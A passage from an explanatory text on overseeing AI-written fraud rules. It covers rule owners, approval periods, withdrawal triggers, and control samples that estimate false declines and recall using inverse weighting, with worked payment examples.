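Before release, the firm should name one person as the rule's owner, who can withdraw the rule without asking anyone. The owner receives the alarms and the control sample's results. If the owner leaves, the firm has to name a new one before the rule can continue. The AI that wrote the rule may prepare the evidence for renewing its approval, but it should not be able to grant the renewal.

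Six months would be a reasonable first approval period for the payment rule. By then the firm would have reliable results for about the first four months. The firm should also decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the approval. An exclusion could lapse, so the rule applies to everyone again. A rule that declines payments could require an identity check instead, and a network rule that only alerts an analyst could keep running while its owner reviews it.

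Some rules will fail before their expiry date. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a filter that retrains itself when it detects that its performance may be falling, which significantly reduced the number of retrainings. A firm can likewise set triggers for withdrawing its rules. It should choose the thresholds before release, because people who have worked on a rule can usually find a reason to keep it in use.

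Processor time and error messages can trigger an automatic withdrawal within minutes, but the number of matches needs more care. If the firm withdrew the rule whenever the rule declined more than 600 payments in a day, twice the expected number, it would limit the damage from a faulty rule but also lose the rule during a large wave of fraud. A fraudster could even force the withdrawal by sending hundreds of matching payments. At 600 declines, the firm should therefore alert the rule's owner and switch from declining matching payments to requiring an identity check.

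The acceptance statement's limit of 200 wrong declines a day also needs a trigger, but the firm can't count wrong declines without knowing which declined payments were legitimate.

### The control sample

Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, points out that a firm never learns whether a declined payment was fraudulent. Complaints are a poor guide because many honest customers use another card instead of complaining, and fraudsters can complain too. Calling customers helps, but those who answer may not be typical, and someone who has taken over an account may have changed its phone number. To observe the outcomes, the firm has to let through some payments it would otherwise decline.

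A control sample is a small random share of flagged events on which the rule takes no action. The payment rule declines about 9,000 payments in a 30-day month. If the firm lets 1% of them through, the sample contains 90 payments, each representing 100 that the rule flagged.

| Result in the control sample | Payments | Estimate for all 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 1,800 |
| Fraudulent | 72 | 7,200 |

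The firm therefore estimates that the rule flags 1,800 legitimate payments a month, or 60 a day. Getting this estimate costs the firm $10,800 (72 frauds at $150 each), about 1% of the roughly $1 million a month that the rule saves.

Because the sample has only 90 payments, the true number of legitimate ones could be from about 1,100 to 2,700 a month. Even the higher figure is far below the acceptance statement's limit of 6,000 a month. A rule exactly at that limit would have about 60 legitimate payments in the sample, so if the firm sets the trigger at 50, it will catch such a rule about 99% of the time.

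The sample also lets the firm estimate recall. In Manapat's example, a model would block 100,000 of a million payments, but Stripe lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each represents 20 payments the model would block, so the model flags an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the payments it would have allowed, so its estimated recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%.

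This is inverse weighting, the method used for the earlier estimate of misses. A payment that had a probability p of going through counts as 1/p payments. The probability can vary between payments, and Manapat recommends letting through more of those with borderline model scores and fewer of those that are almost certainly fraud.

Suppose the payment firm's statistical model divides the 9,000 declines into 6,000 near-certain frauds, of which 5% are in fact legitimate, and 3,000 doubtful payments, of which half are. The firm lets through 0.5% of the first group and 2% of the second, which is again 90 payments. On average it finds 1.5 legitimate payments in the first group and 30 in the second, so the estimate is

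1.5 × 200 + 30 × 50 = 1,800

The expected cost falls from $10,800 to about $8,800, and the estimate's typical error falls from about 380 payments to 310. But the estimates become unstable when the probability of letting a payment through is very small. Manapat's team sometimes let through only one in 10,000 of the most suspicious payments. Each of these counted as 10,000 payments, so the estimates jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day measurement period.

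Even a payment that goes through may get the wrong label. In an invented example, Dhama assumes that a third of approved frauds are never reported. If that happened here, only 48 of the 72 frauds would be reported, and the firm would estimate 4,200 wrong declines a month instead of 1,800. With just 90 payments, analysts can call every cardholder to check the labels.

For each sampled payment, the firm also has to turn off every rule that would decline it, since any rule left on could still stop the payment. Manapat adds that a fraudster often tries the same card several times, so the firm should let through either all of those attempts or none. The sampling also has to be unpredictable. If the firm sampled every card number ending in 00, fraudsters could discover the pattern and buy those cards to get past the rules.

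### Where the action should not be withheld

The payment firm can estimate the cost of its control sample because it knows roughly what a fraud costs. But a hospital that withheld a ransomware rule on 1% of matches could lose its whole network to a single attack, and no estimate of false positives would be useful enough to justify that risk. The law may also forbid letting an event through, as with a payment to someone under sanctions.

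Even a small loss may fall on someone other than the firm. Manapat explains that the merchant usually loses the money after a dispute. A payment company that lets suspected fraud through to test its own system should therefore repay the merchant, though the cardholder will still have to report the fraud. The company could set a monthly budget for these losses and exclude payments above $1,000 from the test, but the test would then not measure the rule's errors on larger payments.

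Other kinds of rule may not need this sort of control sample. An analyst can open a random sample of quarantined emails without delivering them. A security team can run a blocked file on an isolated machine, or send a blocked web request to a copy of the server that holds no real data. With a system like Michigan's, staff could investigate a random sample of fraud findings before the agency demanded any money. Waiting would only delay collecting real debts, and it would spare people who had done nothing wrong.
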